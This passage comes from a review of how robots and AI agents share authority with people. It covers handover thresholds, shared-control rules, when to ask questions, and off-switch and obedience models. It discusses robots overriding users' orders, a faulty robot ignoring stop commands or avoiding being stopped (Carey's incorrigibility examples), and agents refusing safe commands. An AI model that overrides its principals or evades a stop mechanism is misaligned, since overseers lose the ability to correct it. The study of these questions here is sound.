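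*PICA* (2026) manages the same kind of handover, between a fast robot controller and GPT-6 Astra, in a different way. The system calls Astra only if at least four of its latest five assessments favour doing so, and it waits after each intervention before it can call again. In simulation, a version with these safeguards succeeded in 98.5% of attempts, compared with 95.0% when Astra checked every proposed action. This suggests that constant oversight by Astra can reduce success as well as requiring more calls to it. However, neither *PICA*'s main comparisons nor those of Li and colleagues remove the safeguards alone, so we can't tell how much of the success came from steadier switching.

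Using two thresholds also makes the agent slower to react. In the six readings above, the agent with two thresholds keeps helping at 0.59 and 0.58, where the agent with one threshold would be playing to win. The gap between the thresholds should be only slightly larger than the value's usual fluctuation and the drop that helping causes.

Choosing one mode for the whole match would avoid switching, but it would waste information gained during play. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using their fast controller and a copy retrained on the slower agent's rescues. Picking one controller at the start of each attempt raised the success rate by 18.0 percentage points over the original controller, while switching between them during the attempt raised it by 23.6.

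### A combination missing from training

The adaptive rule sometimes has the agent play to win with a person on the team. The agent never did this in training, where the gate was 0 only in agent-only matches. It may therefore act as if its human teammate will respond as another agent would, for instance by joining an attack at once. The agent also never changed mode in the middle of a match during training.

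Min and colleagues ran into a related problem. Their small model had learned only from its own attempts at the tasks. When the better model handed back control in an unfamiliar situation, the small one sometimes chose actions the simulation did not allow.

This fault may be mild in RLHG, because Wukong also trained only with other agents and can still play with people. A simple check is to set ξ to 1 and compare RLHG's win rate with Wukong's in the same mixed teams. RLHG never helps at that setting, so a lower win rate would mean its task mode has become worse. This check won't detect problems caused by switching, so a designer should also look for a drop in performance just after the gate changes.

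The remedy is to set the gate at random in training matches with the human model, sometimes changing it partway through a match, and to leave out the human reward while the gate is 0. The agent would then learn both to win alongside a person and to help them.

### How to choose the threshold

Gao and colleagues leave the choice of ξ to the player's preference. But a player can't be expected to know what a normalised value of 0.6 means, so the designer has to translate the setting into wins and personal scores. The evidence above suggests this procedure:

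1. Set a minimum win rate, for each skill group if necessary.
2. Check the agent's task mode at ξ = 1, and retrain it with a varied gate if it wins less often than Wukong.
3. Convert the value into a chance of winning, using the results of past matches.
4. Measure the gain and cost of help. Save the game at many different moments and continue it from each one twice, once with help for the next minute and once without. Compare the player's scores and the win rates at each level of the chance of winning.
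5. If the cost per point gained falls steadily as the chance of winning rises, use a single ξ. If the cost is highest in close matches, add a low threshold or use the gain-against-cost test directly.
6. Choose the gap between the starting and stopping thresholds, then try a range of values for ξ. Compare each one with an agent that helps for the same share of the time, in stretches of similar length, but at random moments.
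7. Choose the lowest ξ that meets the minimum win rate and beats random help, and confirm the result in new matches.

The fourth step requires a simulator that can restart from a saved moment. Li and colleagues used one to compare 1,000 pairs of actions, each pair starting from the same situation. Measuring the drop in win rate takes many more matches. With 10,000 separate matches of each kind and a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 4-point drop but not a 1-point drop. Starting both continuations from the same moment may reduce the error.

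An invented sweep shows how the last two steps work:

| ξ | Time spent helping | Wins per 100 | Wins per 100 with equal help at random | Player's personal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44 | 44 | 9.0 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 47.5 | 46.4 | 8.1 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 50.5 | 48.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 51.5 | 50.8 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 52 | 52 | 6.0 |

If the team must win at least 50 of 100 matches, the designer should choose 0.6, which gives the player a score of 7.2. An agent that helped at random could meet the same minimum only by helping no more than 25% of the time, and the player would then score about 6.8. Timing the help well therefore raises this player's score by about 0.4 points.

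The final check needs new matches because the best of several settings may have scored well by luck. Li and colleagues, for example, set their thresholds on one group of simulated scenes and tested them on another. For RLHG, the check should also include real players of different skill levels, since a threshold that suits the human model may give weaker players too little help or make them lose too many matches.

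## Deciding when to carry out the person's own action

Players in *Honor of Kings* always control their own heroes, so an agent there can help them only through its own actions. In *shared autonomy*, a person and an agent steer the same robot or vehicle, so the agent also has to decide what to do with each of the person's commands. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) divides such decisions into three stages: one side proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the evaluation determines what the machine does. The agent can accept the person's action, change it or ask what they want, and it often has to choose without knowing their goal.

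### The tolerance rule

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule that lets mildly bad actions through but stops very bad ones. Tan and colleagues later compared their limits on interventions with it. For every action available in situation s, the agent estimates the expected return, Q(s, a). It discards the actions that fall too far below the best, then carries out whichever of the rest is most similar to the person's. An action survives if

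Q(s, a) − Q_worst ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (Q_best − Q_worst)

where Q_best and Q_worst are the values of the best and worst actions in that situation. The tolerance lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the best action survives and the agent has full control. At 1, every action survives and the agent obeys blindly. The rule subtracts Q_worst because values can be negative. Without the subtraction, if all the values were negative, even the best action could fail the test.

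The table gives invented examples with four possible actions.

| Values of the four actions | Value of the person's action | Tolerance | Lowest value allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 4 | Agent replaces it |
| 10, 8, 3, 0 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | Agent carries it out |
| 10, 8, 3, −90 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 | Agent carries it out |
| 10, 9.9, 9.8, 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 9.82 | Agent replaces it |

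In the first row, the agent switches to the action worth 10 or the one worth 8, whichever is more like the person's. In the third row, the person's action is still 7 points below the best, but the agent carries it out even with a tolerance of 0.1, because one disastrous alternative widens the range of values from 10 points to 100. In the last row, the agent overrules the person to gain 0.2 points.

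The same tolerance can therefore allow a large loss in one situation and forbid a trivial one in another. When one wrong move would be disastrous, the rule blocks that move but allows larger losses from the others. A designer who wants to limit the actual loss could instead accept any action within, say, 5 points of the best. The right number of points would depend on the scale of the reward, and the same dependence made Tan and colleagues' fixed penalty hard to set.

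Reddy and colleagues tested their rule in the lunar lander game, which had six actions combining three steering commands with the main engine on or off. The agent could not see the landing site, but it received the pilot's command as an input and could learn to use it as evidence of where the pilot wanted to go. The pilot could therefore guide the agent even when it did not carry out their commands.

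| Simulated pilot | Landed at the site: alone → with agent | Crashed: alone → with agent | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often repeats its previous action | 15% → 28.7% | 75% → 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Sometimes acts at random | 15% → 24% | 70% → 16% | 0.5 |
| Steers towards the site but never uses the main engine | 0% → 6% | 100% → 65% | 0.2 |
| None (agent flies by itself) | 2.6% | 15.6% | 0 |

Of the tolerance values the researchers tried, about 0.5 was best for the first two pilots and 0 was best for the third. The first two know how to land but make intermittent mistakes, so many of their commands are worth carrying out. The third pilot's commands show where the landing site is, but carrying them out literally leads to a crash.

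The agent also adapted to the pilot it trained with. In another test, an agent trained with the third pilot landed at the right site in 46% of attempts, while agents trained with other pilots, or with none, did so in at most 10%. The gap between this 46% and the 6% in the table suggests the results for this pilot were not very stable.

Twelve people then made 30 landing attempts alone and 30 with an agent. Reddy and colleagues had strengthened the lander's legs, because the standard game was too hard for people, and chose a tolerance of 0.6 by judgement. When a participant pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the agent took over. With the agent, every participant landed at the right site significantly more often and crashed significantly less often than alone. Participants thought the agent helped them avoid crashes, but that it was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the craft too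 aggressively, which hindered its descent.

These teams also succeeded more often than the agent did by itself, but they crashed more often. The agent's low crash rate is weak evidence of skill, because in about four out of five solo attempts in the simulations, it neither crashed nor landed at the right site.

Four people also flew a real drone, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to the pilot. The tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot chose when to take control. Pilots tended to turn the camera towards the object first and then leave the landing to the agent. They again did better with the agent than alone, though Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal.

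The rule depends on accurate value estimates. If the agent misreads the person's goal, it undervalues the action they need and replaces it. If it underestimates the value of the worst action, other bad actions score higher by comparison, and the agent carries them out. This second error may be common, because an agent that has learned to avoid terrible actions gets little new data about how bad they are.

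### From a fixed tolerance to changing amounts of help

The 2018 rule is now mainly a baseline for newer methods, many of which vary the amount of help from moment to moment. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* explains that they do this because too little help leaves the user with a high workload, and too much can erode their sense of control.

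McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, removed the tolerance altogether. Their agent replaces the person's action only if

Q(s, agent's action | g) > Q(s, person's action | g) for every possible goal g

For example, steering left may be right for one landing site and wrong for another, so the agent leaves that choice to the pilot. Stopping the craft from flipping over helps wherever the pilot wants to land, so the agent steps in.

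Eight people flew the lunar lander without help, with an agent that adjusted every command towards what an expert might do, and with the new rule.

| Outcome | Person alone | Agent always active | Agent steps in only if better for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
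| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

As in 2018, the condition with the fewest crashes did not have the most successes. The constantly active agent prevented crashes, but 28% of its flights ended safely without reaching the site. Participants also felt their inputs mattered more under the new rule.

The new rule depends on how many goals the agent's action is better for, not on how much better it is. It therefore protects the person's choice of goal more than their way of reaching it, since even a tiny improvement is enough for the agent to override their action. The agent can also fail to help if one far-fetched goal would justify the person's mistake. McMahan and colleagues suggest leaving unlikely goals out of the comparison. However, an agent that wrongly excluded the person's real goal could override the actions that led to it.

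The agent can also combine the two commands instead of choosing between them. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, use

executed command = (1 − share) × person's command + share × agent's command

The agent's share rises near obstacles and falls when the goal is unclear. When twelve people used this method to move a cursor to targets, the share averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and reached 0.74 as the agent became more certain of the goal.

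| Method | Targets reached |
|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% |
| Participant sets the agent's share | 86.8% |
| Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% |
| McMahan and colleagues' method | 92.5% |
| Farhadi and colleagues' method | 98.3% |

The ranking of the older methods depends on the task. In a simulated task with a robot arm and three similar bins, the 2018 method succeeded in 74% of attempts, McMahan and colleagues' method in 68%, and the new method in 86%.

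Blending can also turn two good commands into a bad one. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the person steers left around it while the agent steers right. Either command would avoid the obstacle, but an equal blend would hit it. The agent has to recognise such cases and steer to the same side as the person.

Other recent work applies shared autonomy outside games. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) tests an agent on real robots doing precise manipulation. Like Schaff and Walter's copilot, the agent learns a correction to the person's command. The paper identifies the human model as a bottleneck in training, because programs that imitate people need a lot of data and become unreliable when the agent's help takes them into unfamiliar situations. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model.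 For cars, *SAFe-Copilot* (2025) chooses between the driver's plan and the car's. In a set of constructed scenarios, human judges agreed with 92% of its choices.

### When the person should take over

The roles can also be reversed, with the agent in control and the person stepping in when necessary. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calculates when stepping in is worthwhile. In its model, the person and the agent share one objective, but each change of control carries a penalty, such as the effort of refocusing.

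Let h be the person's switching cost and a the agent's. Let D be the future cost that the team would save with the person in control, and p the probability that the person's override actually happens if the agent hasn't requested one. The options compare as follows:

| Option | Expected cost, compared with leaving the agent in control |
|---|---|
| Person overrides unprompted | h − pD |
| Agent requests a handover and the person takes over | h + a − D |

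An unprompted override beats leaving the agent in control if D is above h/p, and beats a handover if D is below a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

p > h / (h + a)

This ratio is the *override threshold*. In Banik and Hovakimyan's simulation, h is 0.3 and a is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.6. Both costs grow with the distance from the target, but the ratio stays the same. If the probability that the person will step in is below the threshold, the team should not count on an unprompted override.

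The agent should still hand over control in that case if D is above h + a, which is 0.5 in this example. With p at 0.3, the paper's printed rule triggers a handover too early, once D exceeds a/(1 − p), or about 0.29.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a target height. The "person" was a second control program that reached the target faster but at greater expense. The total cost was 40.5 with their switching rule, 43.2 with the simulated person always in control and 45.6 with the agent always in control. The switching rule therefore reduced the total by 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives the reductions as 35% and 47%. A simpler rule that gave the person control whenever the drone was far from its target had a total cost of 55.3, which was higher than never switching. Like RLHG's task gate, this rule ignored the benefits and drawbacks of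 each switch.

The simulation gave the switching rule the true value of p, which a real system would have to estimate. Suppose D is 0.6 and the system estimates p as 0.7 when it is really 0.3. It calculates that an unprompted override would save 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.12, slightly more than the 0.10 from a handover, so it doesn't request one. With the true p, relying on the person leads to an expected loss of 0.12. The opposite mistake does little harm in this example, because the system requests a handover and saves 0.10 instead of 0.12.

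Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate p by counting how often the person overrides the agent when it is in control and has not requested a handover. This method treats people as inattentive when they simply had no need to intervene. If the agent flies well for an hour, an alert supervisor has no reason to step in, so the estimate falls just as it would if the supervisor were asleep. The researchers note that people may intervene more readily in some situations than in others, but leave accounting for this to future work.

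### Asking before acting

An agent that is unsure what the person wants can ask. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a household robot that helps people over several days. Every hour, the robot infers what the person intends and then which task would help, and it may ask a question at either stage. One version asks if

P(ask) > cost of asking / cost of an error

where P(ask) is a neural network's estimate of the need for a question. If an error is ten times as costly as a question, the robot asks when P(ask) is above 0.1. The logic is that acting at once has an expected cost equal to the chance of an error times its cost, while a question always costs the same.

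The comparison is correct if P(ask) is the chance that acting would be an error, but the training does not teach the network to estimate that chance. For each example, it minimises

(cost of an error, if acting would be one) × P(don't ask) + (cost of asking) × P(ask)

The average training loss is lowest when P(ask) is 1 wherever a question is worthwhile and 0 everywhere else. Training therefore already accounts for the two costs, and the threshold accounts for them again. This would not matter for a perfectly trained network, whose outputs would all be 0 or 1. A less certain network might output 0.2 for a question that probably isn't worthwhile, and a threshold of 0.1 would make the robot ask it anyway.

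He and colleagues' main version instead learns when to ask by reinforcement learning, with these rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

If q is the chance that a question is needed, asking earns an average reward of q − c and acting earns 1 − 2q. Leaving aside effects on later steps, the robot should ask if q is above (1 + c)/3. Even if c were zero, it should ask only when q is above one third, because it earns no reward for helping correctly after an unnecessary question.

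In tests with ten simulated people in five homes, both versions combined high accuracy with relatively few questions. A version that worked from two examples in its prompt was also accurate but asked the most. Some more cautious versions asked rarely and acted on unresolved doubts. He and colleagues call these two faults over-asking and under-asking, and measure the balance with

clarification utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

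This score penalizes questions heavily. If the score is 0.7, one more question improves it only if the answer raises the robot's chance of success at that step by more than 70 percentage points. The score also doesn't account for how serious an error is, so a robot handling medicines and one fetching cushions would have the same incentive to ask.

The simulated people in *PACT* always gave the right answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, allow for bad ones. After a failed attempt to move an object, their simulated robot either tries the repair that fits its own diagnosis or asks a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 more and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If r is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, the expected costs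 are

acting: 11 − 10r
asking: 6 − 1.5r

The robot should therefore ask if r is below about 0.59. If people always answered correctly, the threshold would be 0.7, so a robot that trusts every answer asks too often. The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. It is 0.82 if the penalty is 1 and 0.24 if the penalty is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

Overestimating and underestimating r both raise the expected cost. A robot that is right 40% of the time but estimates 80% will act, at an expected cost of 7.0, when asking would have reduced it to 5.4. A robot that is right 80% of the time but estimates 40% will ask, at an expected cost of 4.8, when acting would have reduced it to 3.0.

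Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open models that take images and text, and found that the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right, so it was no help in estimating r. The models also asked about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type examined, moving the "cannot be determined" option from last to first in the list cut refusals to diagnose from 78–100% to 0–6%. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on the robot's measured accuracy in past failures and on stated penalties.

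The robot may also be able to find the answer by checking a sensor before asking, which could spare the person many questions. When an object slipped from the gripper, programs trained on camera images identified the cause at most 55% of the time, while one trained on the robot's force sensors did so 99% of the time. Once they received the force data as text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause.

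*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a more general rule without a fixed threshold. The agent samples possible questions and actions, and asks only if the best question, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is worth more than the best immediate action. This penalty can change from moment to moment. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, where a question about one task leaves the person less time for the others. An agent can instead search for the information itself, or do other work until the answer comes. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), also counts the value of staying silent for now, because the person's next action may make the question unnecessary.

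## What obedience costs when the person makes mistakes

An agent that has no time to ask must either follow the person's order or act on its own estimate of what they want. Milli and colleagues worked out what the person loses if a robot always follows orders. In their model, the person knows their own values but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot must infer those values from the orders.

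### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

In each round, the robot can take one of several actions. The value of action a to the person is

R(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

The φs (phi) are features of the action, such as a meal's price and spiciness. The θs (theta) are weights that represent how much the person cares about each feature. The robot can see the features but not the weights.

The person orders each action with a probability proportional to exp(R(a)/β). If β (beta) is close to zero, they almost always order the best action, and if it is very large, they order at random. In between, they make large mistakes less often than small ones. The robot then acts, and its choice does not affect the options in later rounds.

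The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage in round n is

Δₙ = the expected value of [R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it can earn a positive one only by sometimes disobeying.

### Why the best robot never does worse on average

The best robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after every order, including the current one. It then takes the action with the highest expected value. If o is the ordered action,

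max over a of E[R(a) | orders so far] ≥ E[R(o) | orders so far]

A robot that chooses the action with the highest expected value can always choose the one it was ordered to take, so its choice never has a lower expected value than obeying. It will sometimes override a correct order, but on average it does at least as well as a robot that always obeys.

If the person is perfectly rational, every order is the best action under all the weights that remain possible. It is also the best under their average, so the robot always obeys. If the person makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise some of the mistakes. This second result holds only if there are many rounds, the person's way of giving orders stays the same, and the robot did not rule out the true weights at the start.

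In an invented example, a person wants the same drink every morning, either coffee or tea, but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. The right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0. The robot starts by treating both drinks as equally likely to be the favourite, so its best policy is to bring whichever the person has ordered more often, or the latest one ordered if there is a tie. The table also shows a person who orders the wrong drink 40% of the time.

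| Orders so far | Right drink (20% mistakes) | Autonomy advantage | Right drink (40% mistakes) | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.096 | 64.8% | 0.048 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.142 | 68.3% | 0.083 |
| Very many | 100% | 0.2 | 100% | 0.4 |

On the third morning, the robot overrides the first person 16% of the time. It corrects a mistake in 12.8% of cases and overrides a correct order in 3.2%. The difference, 0.096, is its advantage. In the long run, it obeys exactly when the order is right, which is 80% of the time.

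A person who makes more mistakes eventually has more to gain, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated people with different levels of rationality, β. Their simulations had 10 actions and 10 features, and they drew the features and the person's weights at random. They set β to 2 in the simulations where they did not vary it.

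### When the robot proposes and the person decides

The person can also correct a robot by vetoing its plan. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person switch it off. If the person is rational, the robot never does worse by proposing the action first, because the person stops only harmful actions.

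Whether a robot should wait for a fallible person's decision depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, an action is worth either +10 or −10, not acting is worth 0, and the robot is 60% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait if e is below 40%, which is its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure should wait only if e is below 5%.

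Even a perfectly rational person can give a bad order if they lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

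| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average of 1. If the assistant runs old-system code at once and waits for permission only when it has new-system code, the average is 1.75. The assistant could do better still by telling the person which kind of code it has. The person would then run only compatible code, for an average of 2.

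The rule that a robot should always obey a rational person holds only if the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. When the person doesn't, the robot can often help more by informing them than by overruling them.

### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

The coffee robot assumed that the person always wants the same drink. Suppose they want coffee on four days out of five and tea on the fifth, and always order the one they want. Their orders look the same as those of a coffee drinker who makes mistakes 20% of the time, so after many orders the robot brings coffee every day, even when they want tea. Its autonomy advantage is now −0.2 instead of +0.2.

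This robot's model is missing the feature that makes the person want tea on some days. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct model, and they still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

Suppose a robot chooses among ten meals and knows only their prices. Someone who cares only about price would order either the cheapest meal or the most expensive one. If the person orders the fourth cheapest because they like it, no weight on price can explain the order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. Adding features such as spiciness gives the robot more ways to explain an order. Some of these explanations will be wrong, but they make the robot more likely to obey while it learns.

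### Obeying early and testing the model

A robot can also infer the weights by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights that make the orders so far most probable. After one order, these are weights that make the ordered action the best, if any such weights exist, so the robot obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. (They have to limit the size of the weights, because larger ones can always make the order slightly more probable.)

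The best robot may disobey even the first order because it also uses its prior beliefs. Suppose that 90% of people prefer coffee, and a new user who makes mistakes 20% of the time orders tea. The chance that they really want tea is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

so the best robot brings coffee. On the first morning, it therefore brings everybody coffee and is right 90% of the time, while a maximum-likelihood robot obeys and is right 80% of the time. But if this user comes from a group in which half prefer tea, always bringing coffee is right only 50% of the time, and obeying is still right 80% of the time.

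Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that the robot doesn't need to know how often the person makes mistakes. In this model, a wrong value of β makes all the estimated weights too large or too small by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The best robot does need an accurate value. If the user ordered the wrong drink only 5% of the time, the chance that they wanted tea would be 68%, and the robot should bring tea.

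A maximum-likelihood robot should obey nearly every first order, so first-order disobedience is a sign of a bad model. Milli and colleagues use this to test the model. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys each order and checks whether it would have obeyed if it had estimated the weights from that order alone. If it would have disobeyed more than rarely, it keeps obeying from then on. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

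The test can't detect every bad model. In the coffee example, each order makes sense on its own, because a person who orders tea might prefer tea. With ten actions and nine random features, each action is the best under some set of weights, so a robot missing one of ten features would pass the test.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse failure, in which the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts every order correctly because both actions look the same to it. Once the trial period ends, it takes the bad action every time.

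### Whose loss counts

The autonomy advantage measures value to the person, which may differ from success at the agent's task. Suppose a player in *Honor of Kings* orders an agent to help with a monster, and this lowers the team's chance of winning by five percentage points. If the player values the monster enough to accept that drop, the order was not a mistake, and obeying it leaves them no worse off by their own values. The proof in favour of disobedience does not justify refusing such an order for the sake of the win.

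Obeying a mistaken order can also help the agent win but keep the player from getting what they want. A player who mainly wants highlights might order an attack on the enemy base too soon and win before getting any. Win-rate losses alone therefore cannot show whether an agent obeys too much. Similarly, if the agent's estimates of value leave out the person's goals, the tolerance rule in shared control may block an action that the person has good reason to take.

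In programming, the person and the agent usually share the goal of working code, so the harm from a mistaken instruction is easier to see. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five language models 538 faulty Python programs to repair. The instruction correctly identified the bug in one condition and confidently placed it in the wrong part of the program in another. The table shows how many repaired programs passed all their tests.

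| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 | 459 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 | 323 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 | 353 |
| GLM-5 | 466 | 302 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 | 313 |

These gaps overstate the damage from obedience because they also include the help the model gets from a correct diagnosis. Comparing the wrong diagnosis with no diagnosis is fairer, and the three open models (the last three in the table) still did worse with the wrong diagnosis.

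When the researchers separately asked the models whether the wrong diagnosis was correct, they usually answered no. So the models could often spot the mistake but did not use that ability when making the repair. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so explicitly checking the instruction before each repair might have prevented some of the failures, though the experiment did not test this.

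### Reasons to obey anyway

Obeying can be sensible even when the robot calculates that disobeying is better, because the calculation may be wrong. In the example of the new user, overriding the order gains 0.1 points if the 90% figure applies to that user and loses 0.3 points if the user comes from the evenly divided group. The robot should therefore override only if it is more than 75% sure that the figure applies.

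When a mistake could be disastrous, even a small chance of a bad model matters. In one of Carey's examples, the person can gain at most 2 points, and there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to stop and loses 50 points. This lowers the average result by 2.5 points, more than the person could gain. If the designers program the robot to stop whenever the person tells it to, the person can average 0.9 points. Carey recommends a small, separate stop mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. The mechanism also has to be hard for the robot to avoid, since in another example the faulty robot takes a route on which the person can't stop it.

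Askell and Carlsmith give a similar reason in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models. They want the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when it is confident in its reasoning, because its values or beliefs may be flawed. They distinguish this from blind obedience, since a model can let people stop it and still refuse to help with something harmful.

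People may also have a right to decide for themselves, even if the robot would choose better. Milli and colleagues' model can partly represent this with a feature for whether the robot followed the order. On the third morning in the first coffee example, the robot is 80% sure of the person's favourite drink when it overrides them, so it expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If having their order followed is worth more than 0.6 points to the person, the robot should obey. A robot whose model lacks this feature will disobey too much.

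Others treat the right to decide as a limit on what the agent may do, not as one more preference to weigh. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that its models should follow instructions according to a chain of command, subject to hard rules that users can't override. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people. This is a strong objection to a model that imposes its developer's values, but a weaker one to a robot that, like the coffee robot, tries to correct an order to match the user's own values.

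The right to decide is also weaker when other people bear the risk. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that users should be able to override a robot's refusal if the danger is only to themselves, but not if it is to others, who can't consent in the same way. They would also let users override refusals of illegal or unethical orders if the users understand what they are doing and accept liability. OpenAI's hard rules are stricter and include some against breaking the law.

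The more permissive approach makes sense for one of their examples, a passenger who forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. It works less well for another, an order to send phishing emails, because the victims of fraud can't consent either, and holding the user liable may not get their money back. Harm to other people seems a better test than whether the objection to an order concerns safety, law or ethics.

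### A benchmark for refusing orders

A robot that doubts an order can also object to it openly. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) recommends that a robot check whether the person's apparent plan fits both the person's immediate aim and the robot's own standing goals, such as keeping the person safe. If the plan doesn't fit, the robot can suggest an alternative, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order. A guide robot might propose another route before its user reaches a dangerous crossing. Mirsky warns that a refusal can reduce trust even when it leads to a good result.

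*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures both safety and trust. A simulated person gives a robot commands, some of them risky, and the robot has only an imperfect estimate of the risk. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. Fixed equations determine how the simulated person's trust and mood change in response.

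A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands. Refusing whenever the estimated risk was above a threshold reduced this to 25.8%. The table shows four agents trained by reinforcement learning and tested first with the types of simulated people they had trained with, then with new types under altered conditions, such as noisier risk estimates.

| Training method | Harm on risky commands: familiar → altered | Refusals per episode: familiar → altered |
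|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 1.7% → 9.9% | 14.2 → 27.9 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9% → 11.4% | 16.6 → 25.5 |
| PPO that blocks unsafe actions | 1.3% → 8.3% | 15.6 → 31.2 |
| PPO with a limit on safety violations | 1.5% → 8.9% | 16.9 → 30.1 |

According to the abstract, blocking unsafe actions "eliminates unsafe compliance", but some harm remained even in familiar conditions. Part of the increase in harm under altered conditions may have come from tests in which obeying a risky command was more likely to cause harm, not from worse decisions by the robot.

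The trained agents also refused more safe commands. In a separate comparison, a standard PPO agent refused 19.2 commands per episode, of which 78% were justified refusals, while the threshold rule refused 10.6, of which 91% were justified. That is about four unjustified refusals per episode for the PPO agent and one for the rule. Removing the options to ask a question or suggest an alternative raised standard PPO's rate of harm in familiar conditions from 1.7% to 5.0%.

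To set the benchmark's social responses, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to rate a robot's behaviour in ten written scenarios. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative. The scenarios included no plain refusals, so the ratings can't show how much the explanations helped.

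Every order in these scenarios was also clearly dangerous, so refusing was always right. The high ratings are evidence that people trust a robot that refuses for a good reason. Researchers would also need to include scenarios with safe orders to find out how much trust a robot loses when it wrongly refuses.

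## Measuring what the person gains and the task loses

An agent that gives up some task success to help a person is worth using only if the person gains enough in return, so designers have to measure both the gain and the loss. Gao and colleagues tested RLHG for both with 30 people playing *Honor of Kings*. The players' personal scores clearly improved, but the test was too small to show whether the help caused more lost matches, or how many.

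### The test with people

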